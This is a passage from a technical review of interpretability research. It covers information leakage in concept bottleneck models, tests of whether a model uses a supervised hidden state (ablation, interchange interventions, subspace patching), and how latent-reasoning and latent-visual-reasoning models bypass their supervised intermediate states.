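where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. To compute it, they run the model on test data and record each predicted concept along with its true value and the correct answer. They estimate $I(\hat{c}_i; y)$ with a method based on the distances between neighbouring data points, do the same for the true concept, and subtract. A negative difference means that the model has learned the concept poorly, so it counts as zero. The model's overall score is the average over concepts. The inter-concept score makes a similar comparison between pairs of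 predicted concepts and pairs of true ones.

In the pens example, suppose every box holds 9 pens and the number of boxes is equally likely to be three or four. The true step is always 9, so it carries no information about whether the answer is 27 or 36. The answer can be determined from the size of the lead, which therefore carries one bit of information, and $H(y)$ is also one bit. The score is therefore 1, the maximum, even though the readout is right every time.

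Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores on models that can't leak by construction, because their second stage was trained on true concepts and received only yes-or-no values. These models scored close to zero on every dataset. The researchers also compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, both models got every concept and every answer right on pictures of simple shapes. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed at 100% accuracy and the other fell to about 33%, because the replacement deleted the extra information that the second model relied on. The second model also had the higher leakage score. Across eight experimental settings, the correlation between task leakage and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

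The task score has blind spots, because it considers one concept at a time and subtracts. It can miss information that only a combination of predicted values reveals, and a poorly learned concept can lose as much information about the answer as it leaks. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by asking what all the predicted concepts together add once the true ones are known:

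$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, and use the difference between their average losses as their estimate of leakage. On synthetic data, where they controlled the amount of leakage, the estimate fell as leakage fell in nearly all settings. It was occasionally negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values are hard to trust.

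### Remedies and their costs

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they put more weight on the concept loss, but it levelled off above zero, and very high weights often spoiled learning of the task itself. Leakage was also worse when the second stage received raw scores instead of probabilities. Leaving out some of the concepts needed for the task increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

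Training the two stages separately helps only if the second stage learns from the true concept labels. In the parity experiment, the stages were trained separately, but the second stage was trained on the first stage's predictions, so it learned to use whatever information they contained. A second stage trained only on true labels can't learn to use extra information in the predictions.

Converting the predictions to yes or no removes their sizes, along with any legitimate information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which uncertainty about the concept predicted the answer. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft values and 51.9% with hard ones. They recovered most of the loss by running the first stage many times with random neurons switched off and averaging the yes-or-no votes. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the parity test stayed at chance.

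Enough yes-or-no values can together describe the input in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by randomly splitting the space of images in two. With 100 such concepts, a network predicted parity correctly 78.3% of the time from the true yes-or-no labels and 92.4% of the time from soft predictions. Only the difference counts as leakage under the definitions above, because the true labels already contain the information that gives 78.3% accuracy.

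Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the concept loss, which requires a representation to contain all the information about its concept but allows it to contain other information too. They add a penalty that pulls the representation towards a fixed point for each concept value, such as +3 for yes and −3 for no. This is a target-vector loss whose target depends only on the label. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the representation, so small deviations from the target can carry very little information. Noise of that size would mask the difference of 0.09 between the two pens states.

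The table compares percentage accuracy with and without these last two remedies. The clothing results and the first row for birds come from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

| Remedy | Task | Ordinary soft values | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no concepts | Digit parity | 67.3 | 50.5 |
| Yes-or-no concepts | Clothing | 91.2 | 52.3 to 57.7 |
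| Yes-or-no concepts | Birds | 73.8 | 67.0 to 70.6 |
| Fixed targets and noise | Shapes of objects | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Fixed targets and noise | Birds | 77.6 | 73.5 |

The largest drops in accuracy are mainly due to uninformative concepts, not the remedies. In the clothing task, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all share the concept "tops", so a classifier that knows the true concepts can reach only 60% accuracy. The other 31 points of the soft model's accuracy came from leakage, and when Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected its concepts, its accuracy fell to about 60%. The concepts in the object task are similarly uninformative about shape. For birds, the full list of true concepts determines the species, so the three to seven points lost by using yes-or-no values better indicate how much a remedy lowers accuracy when the concepts are adequate. Some of that loss probably comes from discarding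 useful uncertainty rather than from removing leakage.

### The case for leakage

If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't do better than the listed concepts allow. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are normally incomplete outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A model then needs some leakage to be useful, and the aim should be to control it.

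The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out, and if each concept's own information stays in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalizes wrong answers given when all the concepts have been set to their true values. This trains the model to answer well from the corrected concepts and whatever extra information survives the correction.

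The main evidence comes from the experiment on bird photographs that used only 22 of the 112 concepts. A leaky model trained with the extra loss term identified 73.3% of species, against 47.6% for a model with minimal leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting its concepts improved its answers further. It also seemed to use the concepts in much the same way as the minimal-leakage model. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. Two minimal-leakage models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.5, while a leaky model trained without the extra loss term shared only 2.0 with the minimal-leakage model.

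This is good evidence that extra information need not stop people from correcting a model. It is weaker evidence about leakage in the sense used here, because the successful model kept its extra information in 500 additional units alongside the 22 concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such side channels as leakage, but the supervised values can still be free of extra information. When the extra information was inside the concept values, correcting them could destroy it. On an animal dataset, using 9 of 85 concepts, jointly trained models of this kind, even with the extra loss term, started out more accurate than the minimal-leakage model, but their accuracy initially dropped as the concepts were corrected.

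The defence also assumes the goal is an accurate classifier that people can correct. But some people supervise intermediate steps to find out how a model reached its answer, and for them a partial explanation that looks complete is a problem in itself.

### From concept scores to hidden states

None of these experiments used a language model, but the arithmetic of the scores does not depend on the kind of input, so it also applies to language models. A language model's later layers also receive the hidden state itself rather than rounded values or probabilities, so they are more like the second stages that received raw scores and leaked more.

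Training probably puts less pressure on a language model than on a bird classifier to leak information into the supervised values. A bird classifier with an incomplete concept list can carry the missing information only in its concept values. In the pens question, the 9 is also not enough to determine the answer, but a language model can look up the number of boxes in the question or store it in an unread direction. The accuracy gaps above therefore don't estimate how much a supervised language model leaks. Removing leakage would also achieve less, because the model could still count by colour outside the supervised values. The parity result suggests that some leakage will occur anyway, as a by-product of similarity between inputs.

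Extra information is also harder to measure in a vector than in a single score. Parisini and colleagues examined models that represent each concept with a vector of 16 numbers, which resembles a designated state more closely than a single score does. Their measure subtracts the mutual information estimated for a yes-or-no label from that estimated for the concept's representation. They could not do this for vectors, because the bias in these estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Instead, they compared the vectors across models and found that more weight on the concept loss tended to increase the information each vector carried about the other concepts. For a designated state, one could apply the measure to a single number, such as the lead of the top value, but this would miss any information stored elsewhere.

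Leakage also affects the results of editing a supervised state. Suppose a model reads its total from the lead, and a researcher replaces the readout part of its state with the readout part from a question about three boxes of 10 pens. The replacement contains both the 10 and a lead of 5.30, so the model answers 30, just as it would if it had multiplied 10 by 3. If the researcher instead writes in a standard 10 with a lead of exactly 5, the model answers 0.

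## How to test whether a supervised state is used

The last example shows that an edit can mislead if the researcher chooses the replacement badly. There are four main tests of whether a model uses a supervised value, and each can rule out different alternatives.

Four models all answer 27 to the question about three boxes of 9 pens, and all have a readable 9 in the designated state. The first multiplies the 9 by 3. The second counts the pens by colour and copies the total from an unread direction. The third, a leaky model, stores the total in the size of the 9's lead. The fourth does not use the designated state and computes the total at other positions. The table shows each model's results on the four tests.

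| Test | Multiplies the 9 | Copies from an unread direction | Reads the lead | Uses other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the step | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Set the whole state to zero | wrong answer | wrong answer | wrong answer | 27 |
| Insert the readout part from two boxes of 10 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 27 |
| Keep the readout part, take everything else from three boxes of 8 | 27 | 24 | 27 | 24 |

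Only the model that multiplies the 9 gives both 30 and 27 in the last two rows. The leaky model passes the last test because its total is in the part the researcher kept.

### Decoding and ablation

Decoding is the weakest test, because a step loss trains the model to pass it whether or not the later layers use the step.

*Ablation* replaces a hidden state with zeros, an average or noise to see whether the output changes. If the answer gets worse, later computation depended on something at that position. It may have depended on the 9, on a total in an unread direction, or on neither, because the replacement itself can disrupt the computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

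*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of ablation. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model process the input as a different question or put it in a state that never occurred in training. Zeroing the state of the model that copies its total does both, because it removes the 27 and gives the later layers a total of 0.

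To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less, so any extra damage from zeros or averages must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the average, and 17.7% as much as a value taken from a random other sentence, so most of the damage from those three replacements came from spoofing.

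Ablation can also miss a state that the model does use. Aswal and colleagues note that other circuits may solve the task once the latent computation is removed. An unchanged answer shows that the model can do without the state, but the state may still have influenced the answer before it was ablated.

### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a hidden state with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the intended steps predict. Let $h$ be the designated state on the original question, $h_{\text{src}}$ the state on the other question, and $P$ the projection onto the readout subspace. The model continues from

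$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{src}} - h)$$

The percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This is a much stricter test than ablation, because many kinds of damage can make an answer wrong but few would turn 27 into exactly 30. The other question must have a different number of boxes, as in the table. Otherwise, multiplication and leakage will both predict 30.

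### Editing a written state

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a careful version of this test on language models that write out their intermediate states. In each problem, the model is given a starting state and a list of moves, and must find the final state. Each of the eight possible states consists of a position, which has four possible values, and one further bit. The position depends only on which moves occur, while the bit also depends on their order. The moves combine according to a group, a mathematical structure with a fixed rule for combining any two elements. The paper uses two eight-element groups, $Q_8$ and $D_8$, which update the bit differently.

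The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained to write the state after every move and then the final state. One comparison model was trained on the same sequences to write only the final state, and a second comparison model was not trained on the task.

The edit takes place at layer 12, at the token that gives the current order bit. From separate examples, Shih and colleagues calculated the average hidden state $\mu(s)$ for each state $s$. They used the differences between averages with opposite order bits to find a subspace $U$ of 16 dimensions. To change $s$ into $\tilde{s}$, which has the same position but the opposite bit, they replaced the hidden state $z$ with

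$$\tilde{z} = z + \Pi_U\,(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s))$$

where $\Pi_U$ is the projection onto $U$. The written token stayed the same, so the text still gave the old bit.

The next test used only cases where the original and edited states lead to different next order bits. The model's prediction followed the edited state in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 91% for $D_8$. It did so in only about 2% of cases when edits of the same rank were made in a random subspace or in the directions perpendicular to $U$. Replacing the whole hidden state with the average for $\tilde{s}$ worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit.

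These figures leave open whether the edit supplies a state or just pushes the model towards a particular answer. Two controls separate these possibilities:

- The move-swap control keeps the edited state and changes the next move. An edit that pushed towards a fixed answer would give the same result whatever the move. In fact, the prediction matched the result of the actual move more often than the result of the alternative, by 57 percentage points for $Q_8$ and 68 for $D_8$.
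- The conflicting-continuation control takes the inserted state from a real sequence in which the next order bit was the opposite of the one the current move should produce. If the inserted state carried its old continuation along, the model might copy it. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 90% for $D_8$. The other 20% and 10% are an upper limit on copying, since a bit has only two values and an ordinary mistake looks the same.

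The second control is the group-walk equivalent of taking the 10 from a question about two boxes, so it tests for one of the most worrying kinds of leakage.

Decoding the order bit did little to establish whether a model used it. The bit could be decoded perfectly at the edited token in all three models, because that token specifies the order, but only the model trained to write intermediate states responded to the edit above chance. The same was true of Mistral-7B, from another developer, where the figures were 93% and 94% with this training and between 44% and 54% without it.

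The results were weaker when the Qwen model wrote its own intermediate states instead of receiving the correct ones. Shih and colleagues kept only the attempts that were correct up to the edit (46% for $Q_8$ and 77% for $D_8$). Among these, the next bit followed the edit in 66% of cases for $Q_8$, below the 70% threshold they had set in advance, and in 90% for $D_8$. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of cases for $Q_8$ and 85% for $D_8$.

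They also traced how the edit reached the next state. In $Q_8$, blocking attention from the edited token to the next state at layer 22 alone removed 94% of the effect. In $D_8$, no single link accounted for more than about a quarter of the effect, but blocking a set of four removed 69%.

The subspace could be much smaller than 16 dimensions. One direction was enough for $Q_8$ and two for $D_8$. In $D_8$, however, editing only the leading direction failed, while editing the directions perpendicular to it still worked. So later layers need not use the direction along which the averages differ most. A supervised readout could also pick out a direction that later layers don't use. If swapping the readout subspace has no effect, the model may still use the step from a second copy elsewhere in the state.

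This is strong evidence that supervision can make a model compute with an intermediate value. But the supervision was on written tokens, not on a readout of hidden states. Every later position can attend to a written state, and the next state is always one move away from it, so reading the last state is an easy way to get the next one right. Training with a step loss on hidden states may not favor using the supervised state in this way, particularly if there is only one such state and the model can compute the answer without it.

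### Unnatural states

A swap combines parts of two hidden states into one that may never occur when the model runs normally. For example, the swapped pens state has a 10 in the readout subspace and 27 in an unread direction. If the model answers 30, its later layers may always multiply the supervised value, or the answer may result from how those layers process a conflict that never occurred in training.

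Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose that natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can produce a point outside the disc, $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They also measured a shift away from natural states in three common methods, including a form of interchange intervention. Such a shift is harmless to many conclusions if it lies in directions that do not affect later computation, but it can be harmful if it activates a normally inactive pathway.

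The size of an edit is one warning sign. Shih and colleagues also studied function vectors, which are averaged outputs of selected attention heads, added to a hidden state to make a model perform a task. On $Q_8$, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the 16-dimensional edit. But at most 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace $U$, so a very different change produced a similar result.

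In two word tasks, the vectors that changed the model's answer were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the hidden states for a correct prompt and a scrambled one. Shortening them to that length removed nearly all their effect. Inserting the actual hidden state from the correct prompt at the same layer also had almost no effect. So the long vectors changed the answer without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer.

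### The subspace patching illusion

Even a swap of ordinary size, with exactly the predicted effect, can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network takes a number $x$ and outputs the same number:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3$$

The first unit contains $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries $x$ to the output.

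If we now replace the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ for an input of 1 with the component for an input of 5, the sum of the first two units rises from 1 to 5. This adds 2 to each unit, so $(1, 0, 1)$ becomes $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The third unit has not changed. The output changed because the replacement used information from the first unit to activate the second, which makes the network appear to get its answer from this direction.

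A supervised readout could produce the same illusion. The readout $h_1 + h_2$ predicts $x$ perfectly, so its step loss is zero. Without a penalty on the weights, training would not remove the weight on $h_2$, because $h_2$ is always zero and contributes nothing to the readout's gradient. An interchange intervention on this readout's subspace would succeed every time. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately would reveal the problem, since neither swap changes the output.

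Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, using sentences about Mary and John. They searched for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. In a block of neurons in layer 8, swapping the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Swapping the activity of the whole block increased the preference by 8%.

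The results were very different for the main hidden state after the same layer. The best direction there reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%. A reduction over 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore, and 123.6% for the whole state.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this removal test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the signal. But part of its direction also has no effect on the output, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If we remove that part and swap again, the output goes from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the third unit is an illusion too. Wu and colleagues prefer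 to see these cases as facts about how networks spread information over many units.

They also question the evidence from GPT-2, because the 46.7% reduction changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a partial shift from a single component can matter.

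The reply shows that the removal test isn't conclusive on its own, but it is less persuasive against the comparison with the whole block, which doesn't depend on dividing a direction into parts. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block might contain two real signals that cancel out. However, they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so it seems unlikely that the block had learned to represent the order of the names.

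The danger is probably smaller for supervised states than in these searches, because the step loss determines the readout subspace and nobody has picked it for its ability to change answers. Designated states are also usually main hidden states, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running such tests because everything the earlier layers add at that position passes through them. The three-unit readout shows that some risk remains, and comparing the swap with a swap of the whole state is a check that takes little extra work.

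### Ruling out other information

A successful swap shows that the model uses a value, but it is harder to show that the model uses nothing else. Suppose the later layers add 6 points to the answer that equals three times the supervised value, and 4 points to the total counted by colour. If a researcher changes the supervised value to 10 and the count by colour is 27, then 30 gets 6 points and 27 gets 4, so the model answers 30 and passes the test. But the count by colour still influences the scores, and could decide the answer to a question where the supervised value is unclear.

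The direct test keeps the readout part of the designated state and replaces everything else, here with values from a question about three boxes of 8. If only the readout part mattered, the probability of 27 would stay the same. In this model, 27 had all 10 points before the replacement, but afterwards it gets 6 and 24 gets 4. The top answer is still 27, but its lower probability shows that the replaced values provide a second route to the answer.

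"Everything else" must include the other positions. If the researcher replaces only the unread directions of the designated state, a model that computes its total from the words of the question will still answer 27. The replacement question must also have the same number of boxes, because the intended solution needs the 3 as well as the 9. More generally, the researcher has to decide what the model may legitimately use besides the supervised value and keep it fixed.

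Replacing the other positions too makes the procedure an interchange intervention that inserts the 9 into a run on the other question. One swap that changes the answer as predicted is evidence that the model uses the 9, but the claim that it uses nothing else has to hold for every replacement. The experiment by Shih and colleagues supports only the claim that the model uses the 9, because their perpendicular edits changed at most 16 of the state's 3,584 dimensions and didn't replace the other positions.

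### Two analyses of latent reasoning

Two papers from 2026 applied some of these tests to Coconut and CODI and came to different conclusions. Chang, Bai and colleagues conclude in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that latent vectors faithfully encode reasoning steps and control the answer. Aswal and colleagues warn that readable patterns in latent vectors do not explain how a model reasons.

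Chang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their evidence for faithfulness comes from decoding. They compared the geometry of the latent vectors with that of the hidden states in written reasoning, and trained a linear map to predict one from the other. They also passed the latent vectors through the vocabulary head, and the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

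Their evidence for control comes from three kinds of intervention. Removing all the latent vectors changed 10.7% of answers. Small edits to an early vector changed 21.5% when they turned it towards a vector associated with an answer, and 24.1% when they followed the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely. Transplanting the whole latent sequence from one problem into another changed only 2.5% of answers, while transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95%.

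These results only weakly support the claim of control. An edit along the answer's gradient shows that changing a vector can change the answer, but this is true of many hidden states, whatever they encode. The transplant is the closest of the three to an interchange intervention, and it had the smallest effect. But Chang and colleagues emphasise that it scored higher than written text on a measure of whether answers move towards the donor problem's answer (48.3% against 30.0%). Their edits to latent vectors also improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but their main results compare this with no edit rather than with a random edit of the same size.

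Aswal and colleagues mostly used GPT-2, a much smaller model, but trained matched controls. Earlier work on ProsQA had found that Coconut's continuous thoughts seem to represent several paths and gradually narrow to the right one. The pause-token model produced the same pattern without feeding any hidden states back. A version of Coconut that did feed them back, but had a disturbed training schedule, showed the reverse pattern.

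In one intervention, they gave the model a different question, restored selected hidden states from the original question, and measured how much of the original output returned. On ProsQA, restoring the latent thoughts had no effect, but restoring the states at the question's tokens had a strong effect. On GSM8K, restoring all the latent thoughts together brought back much of the original output in Coconut and CODI.

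In another intervention, Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each latent thought to which the answer loss was most sensitive. Removing these directions reduced accuracy on GSM8K, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions did not reduce accuracy, but amplifying them strongly could change answers in Coconut and the pause-token model. The researchers conclude that a model's use of its latent thoughts is a matter of degree and varies with the task. They caution that their interventions can produce unnatural states and that the results have more than one possible explanation.

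The two papers disagree more about what decoding shows than about whether latent vectors can affect answers. Aswal and colleagues have the better evidence on decoding, because a pattern that also appears without the proposed mechanism can't be evidence for it. Neither paper changed a particular intermediate value and checked whether the answer changed to match, as Shih and colleagues did. None of the two papers' models had a step loss, so a model trained to hold a 9 in a designated state might do better or worse on that test.

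## Routes around the supervised state

A *bypass* is a route by which a model computes the answer without using the designated state. For example, a model that works out its total at other positions can answer 27 whatever happens to the designated state. A step loss applies to one layer at one position, but a transformer computes at every layer of every position, so it has many such routes.

### Four kinds of route

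Suppose a model with 12 layers reads the pens question, runs through three latent positions and then answers. The trainer supervises the output of layer 8 at the second latent position, where the readout must give 9. The model could still reach 27 in any of these ways:

- Attention straight to the question. The answer position attends to the "three", the "4" and the "5", and its own layers do all the arithmetic.
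- Other token positions. The question mark comes after all the numbers, so the layers there can work out 12 red pens and 15 blue ones. The answer position attends to the question mark and adds the two.
- Other layers at the supervised position. The second latent position may already contain 27 after layer 5, and the answer position can copy it from there in layer 6, before the designated state exists. Or layers 9 and 10 at the second latent position may attend to the question again and compute 27 after the designated state, ignoring the 9.
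- Skips between latent steps. The first latent position holds the 12 and the 15, and the third attends to it directly and adds them.

Coconut feeds each continuous thought back as the input to the next position. Every layer at that position can also attend to the question and to all earlier thoughts, so a latent step can depend on more than the vector fed into it.

Deleting a whole position can give a misleading result. If the answer position copies the 27 from layer 5 of the second latent position, changing the designated state has no effect on the answer, because layer 5 comes before that state. But deleting the position would ruin the answer, and a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that the answer depended on the 9.

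### Latent tokens trained to match an image

Some of the clearest evidence that models bypass supervised states comes from models that answer questions about images. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied a method called latent visual reasoning, in which the model produces several latent tokens before it answers. Each token has a target vector $v_t$, taken from the image features of the region that matters for the question. The loss is

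$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}(h_t, v_t)$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the latent state and its target, and $\lambda = 0.1$. This is a target-vector step loss, so it depends on every direction of the state.

They trained five variants of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 438,000 questions with marked image regions. The baseline uses the loss above. The second adds noise during training to the image features fed to the model at the latent positions. The third drops the matching loss after 1,500 of the 2,500 training steps. The last two split the latent tokens into stages, first matching a wider region and then the exact one, and one of them has an unsupervised stage in between.

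Researchers usually judge such latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the latent and its target point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The table compares this similarity with accuracy on V\*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in images. The last four columns come from the two diagnostics described below.

| Variant | Cosine | Accuracy (%) | Probe at answer state (%) | Probe at latent (%) | Change with zeros (points) | Change with another question's latents (points) |
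|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 32.5 | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Noisy inputs | 0.556 | 71.7 | 66.0 | 41.9 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Loss dropped midway | 0.464 | 69.6 | 64.9 | 33.0 | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 35.6 | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 34.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 |

Across the five variants, the correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy was −0.94, so the models whose latents best matched their targets were the least accurate. But five is a small sample, and the variants fall into two clusters. The two staged variants have high similarity and low accuracy, while among the other three, higher similarity goes with slightly higher accuracy. Zhang, Fang and Liang estimate a range of −0.99 to −0.61 for the correlation by simulating chance variation in each variant's score, but they trained each variant only once, so the range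 doesn't cover variation between training runs. The results show that a closer match need not improve accuracy, but not that it generally reduces it.

### The two diagnostics

In the first diagnostic, a corruption test, Zhang, Fang and Liang altered the vector that the model feeds back at every latent step. They replaced it with zeros, added random noise of three sizes to it, or swapped in the latent from another question. The largest change in any variant was an improvement of 4.2 points, or eight questions out of 191. The baseline lost 2.6 points with zeros but gained 1.6 with another question's latents, so it hardly depended on what its latents contained.

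This test changes only the input to each latent position. The layers at those positions can still attend to the image and the question, so they may rebuild something useful. The result shows that the model hardly needs the vectors it feeds back, but it might still need the positions.

The second diagnostic tests where the answer can be decoded. It uses two probes, one fitted to the hidden state from which the model produces its answer and the other to the last latent the model feeds back. Each probe predicts the correct letter, A to D. In the baseline, the answer-state probe was right 69.1% of the time and the latent probe 32.5%. Since A is correct for 71 of the 191 questions, always guessing A would score 37%, which is better than the latent probe did in four of the five variants.

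The low score at the latent is weak evidence of a bypass, because a model that followed the intended steps could produce it too. Its latent could represent a red umbrella without encoding which letter stands for "red". The high score at the answer state is expected with or without a bypass, because the vocabulary head reads the answer from that state. The corruption test is therefore much stronger evidence of a bypass than the probe scores are.

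Zhang, Fang and Liang also found that variants with a larger gap between the two probe scores lost more accuracy under small amounts of noise (correlation −0.93). But the noise changed the number of correct answers by at most five, so this relationship needs testing on more models.

### The information bottleneck reading

To explain the bypass, the paper uses the information bottleneck, a theory of what makes a good intermediate representation. Let $X$ be the image and question, $Z$ the latent and $Y$ the answer. The theory recommends minimising

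$$\beta\, I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour compression. A good latent keeps little information about the input, but keeps what helps predict the answer.

On this reading, the matching loss handles compression indirectly, because the target describes one small region and a latent that matches it exactly can contain no more than that region's features. Cosine similarity measures only how well this compression worked. The answer loss is supposed to make the latent relevant, but it rewards any computation that leads to the right answer. If the model can get the answer by attending to the image, this loss can be small without any contribution from the latent.

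Zhang, Fang and Liang offer this as an interpretation rather than a proof. Their theory also describes only what the latent contains, so even a high $I(Z;Y)$ would not show that the later layers get the answer from the latent.

### When the image no longer gives the answer

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found the same bypass in four published models. They replaced the latents with zeros, noise or features from an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every model, on both main benchmarks, at least one of these changes kept accuracy within two points of normal. Skipping also removes the latent positions, and it often didn't lower accuracy, so in those cases the models didn't need the positions for extra computation either.

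They then tested whether the direct route to the image explained the bypass. Working with one of the four models, LanteRn, they trained a version in which a mask covered the relevant part of the image, while the latent targets still described that part. At test time, they supplied the correct latents and compared them with replacements:

| Training data | Correct latents (%) | Replaced latents (%) | Trained with pause tokens (%) |
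|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 79 | 78–80 | 79 |
| Relevant region masked | 75 | 59–61 | 59 |
| Rotating Tetris-like shapes | 86 | 25–30 | 34 |

With the original images, the correct latents didn't help. The model began to rely on them once the image no longer contained the same information. In the third row, the image shows a shape before and after a rotation, and the model must apply the same rotation to another shape. The image contains everything needed, but a latent showing the rotation makes the task much easier. A model may therefore use a supervised state even when a bypass exists, if the bypass is hard enough to compute.

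But the model scored this high only when it was given correct latents. When it had to generate its own, its accuracy on the rotation task was only 33%, against 25% for guessing, so a model can learn to use a good intermediate step without learning to produce one. The latents it generated were nearly identical across problems, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also found that latents changed little when the input changed, and became more alike as reasoning continued.

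### Improvement through shared weights

The five variants in *Cosine Misleads* differ in accuracy by up to 14.6 points, but no corruption of the latents changed any variant's accuracy by more than 4.2 points. Zhang, Fang and Liang conclude that the matching loss affects the answer mainly through the model's weights rather than through the latents.

This can happen because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A training step on the step loss moves the designated state, as calculated earlier, but it also changes the answer position's state by approximately

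$$\Delta h_a \approx -\eta\, J_a J_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ and $\eta$ are again the gradient at the designated state and the step size, and $J_k$ and $J_a$ are the derivatives of the two states with respect to the weights. The change can be large even if the answer position never attends to the designated state.

For example, suppose a layer adds two numbers and multiplies the result by a weight $w$, which should be 1 but starts at 0.8. At the designated position, the layer computes $0.8 \times (4+5) = 7.2$. At the answer position, it adds the pens by colour and gets $0.8 \times (12+15) = 21.6$. With the step loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(9w-9)^2$, the gradient for $w$ is $81(w-1) = -16.2$, so a training step of size 0.01 raises $w$ to 0.962. The readout now gives 8.7, and the answer rises to 26.0. The step loss improves the answer because the layer uses the same weight to add the pens by colour.

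An accuracy gain from a step loss is therefore not evidence that the model uses the supervised steps. Because the weights are shared, matching the targets can also make the answer worse by interfering with other computations.

The evidence from *Cosine Misleads* is indirect. None of the five variants was trained without the matching loss from the start, so we can't tell how much that loss helped or hurt overall. The two staged variants also changed the number and order of the latent tokens, and either change could have lowered accuracy. Dropping the loss midway lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, or about one question. The corruption test does rule out the simplest explanation for why some variants did better, which is that their latents contained more useful information at test time.

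### Latent thoughts in chess

Comparing one model before and after further training gives more direct evidence of improvement through the weights. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,002 chess positions with written analysis. Staged training then replaced the first two of the analysis's five sections with four latent thoughts. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for legal moves, with larger rewards for stronger ones.

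On 100 test positions, this last stage raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% and cut false claims of checkmate from 19 to 0. The model still chose the same move as Stockfish, a strong chess program, only about 10% of the time. Kshirsagar then changed the latent thoughts in both versions and measured the percentage of legal moves:

| Latent thoughts | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, on 1,000 positions |
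|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One fixed average vector | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of typical length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
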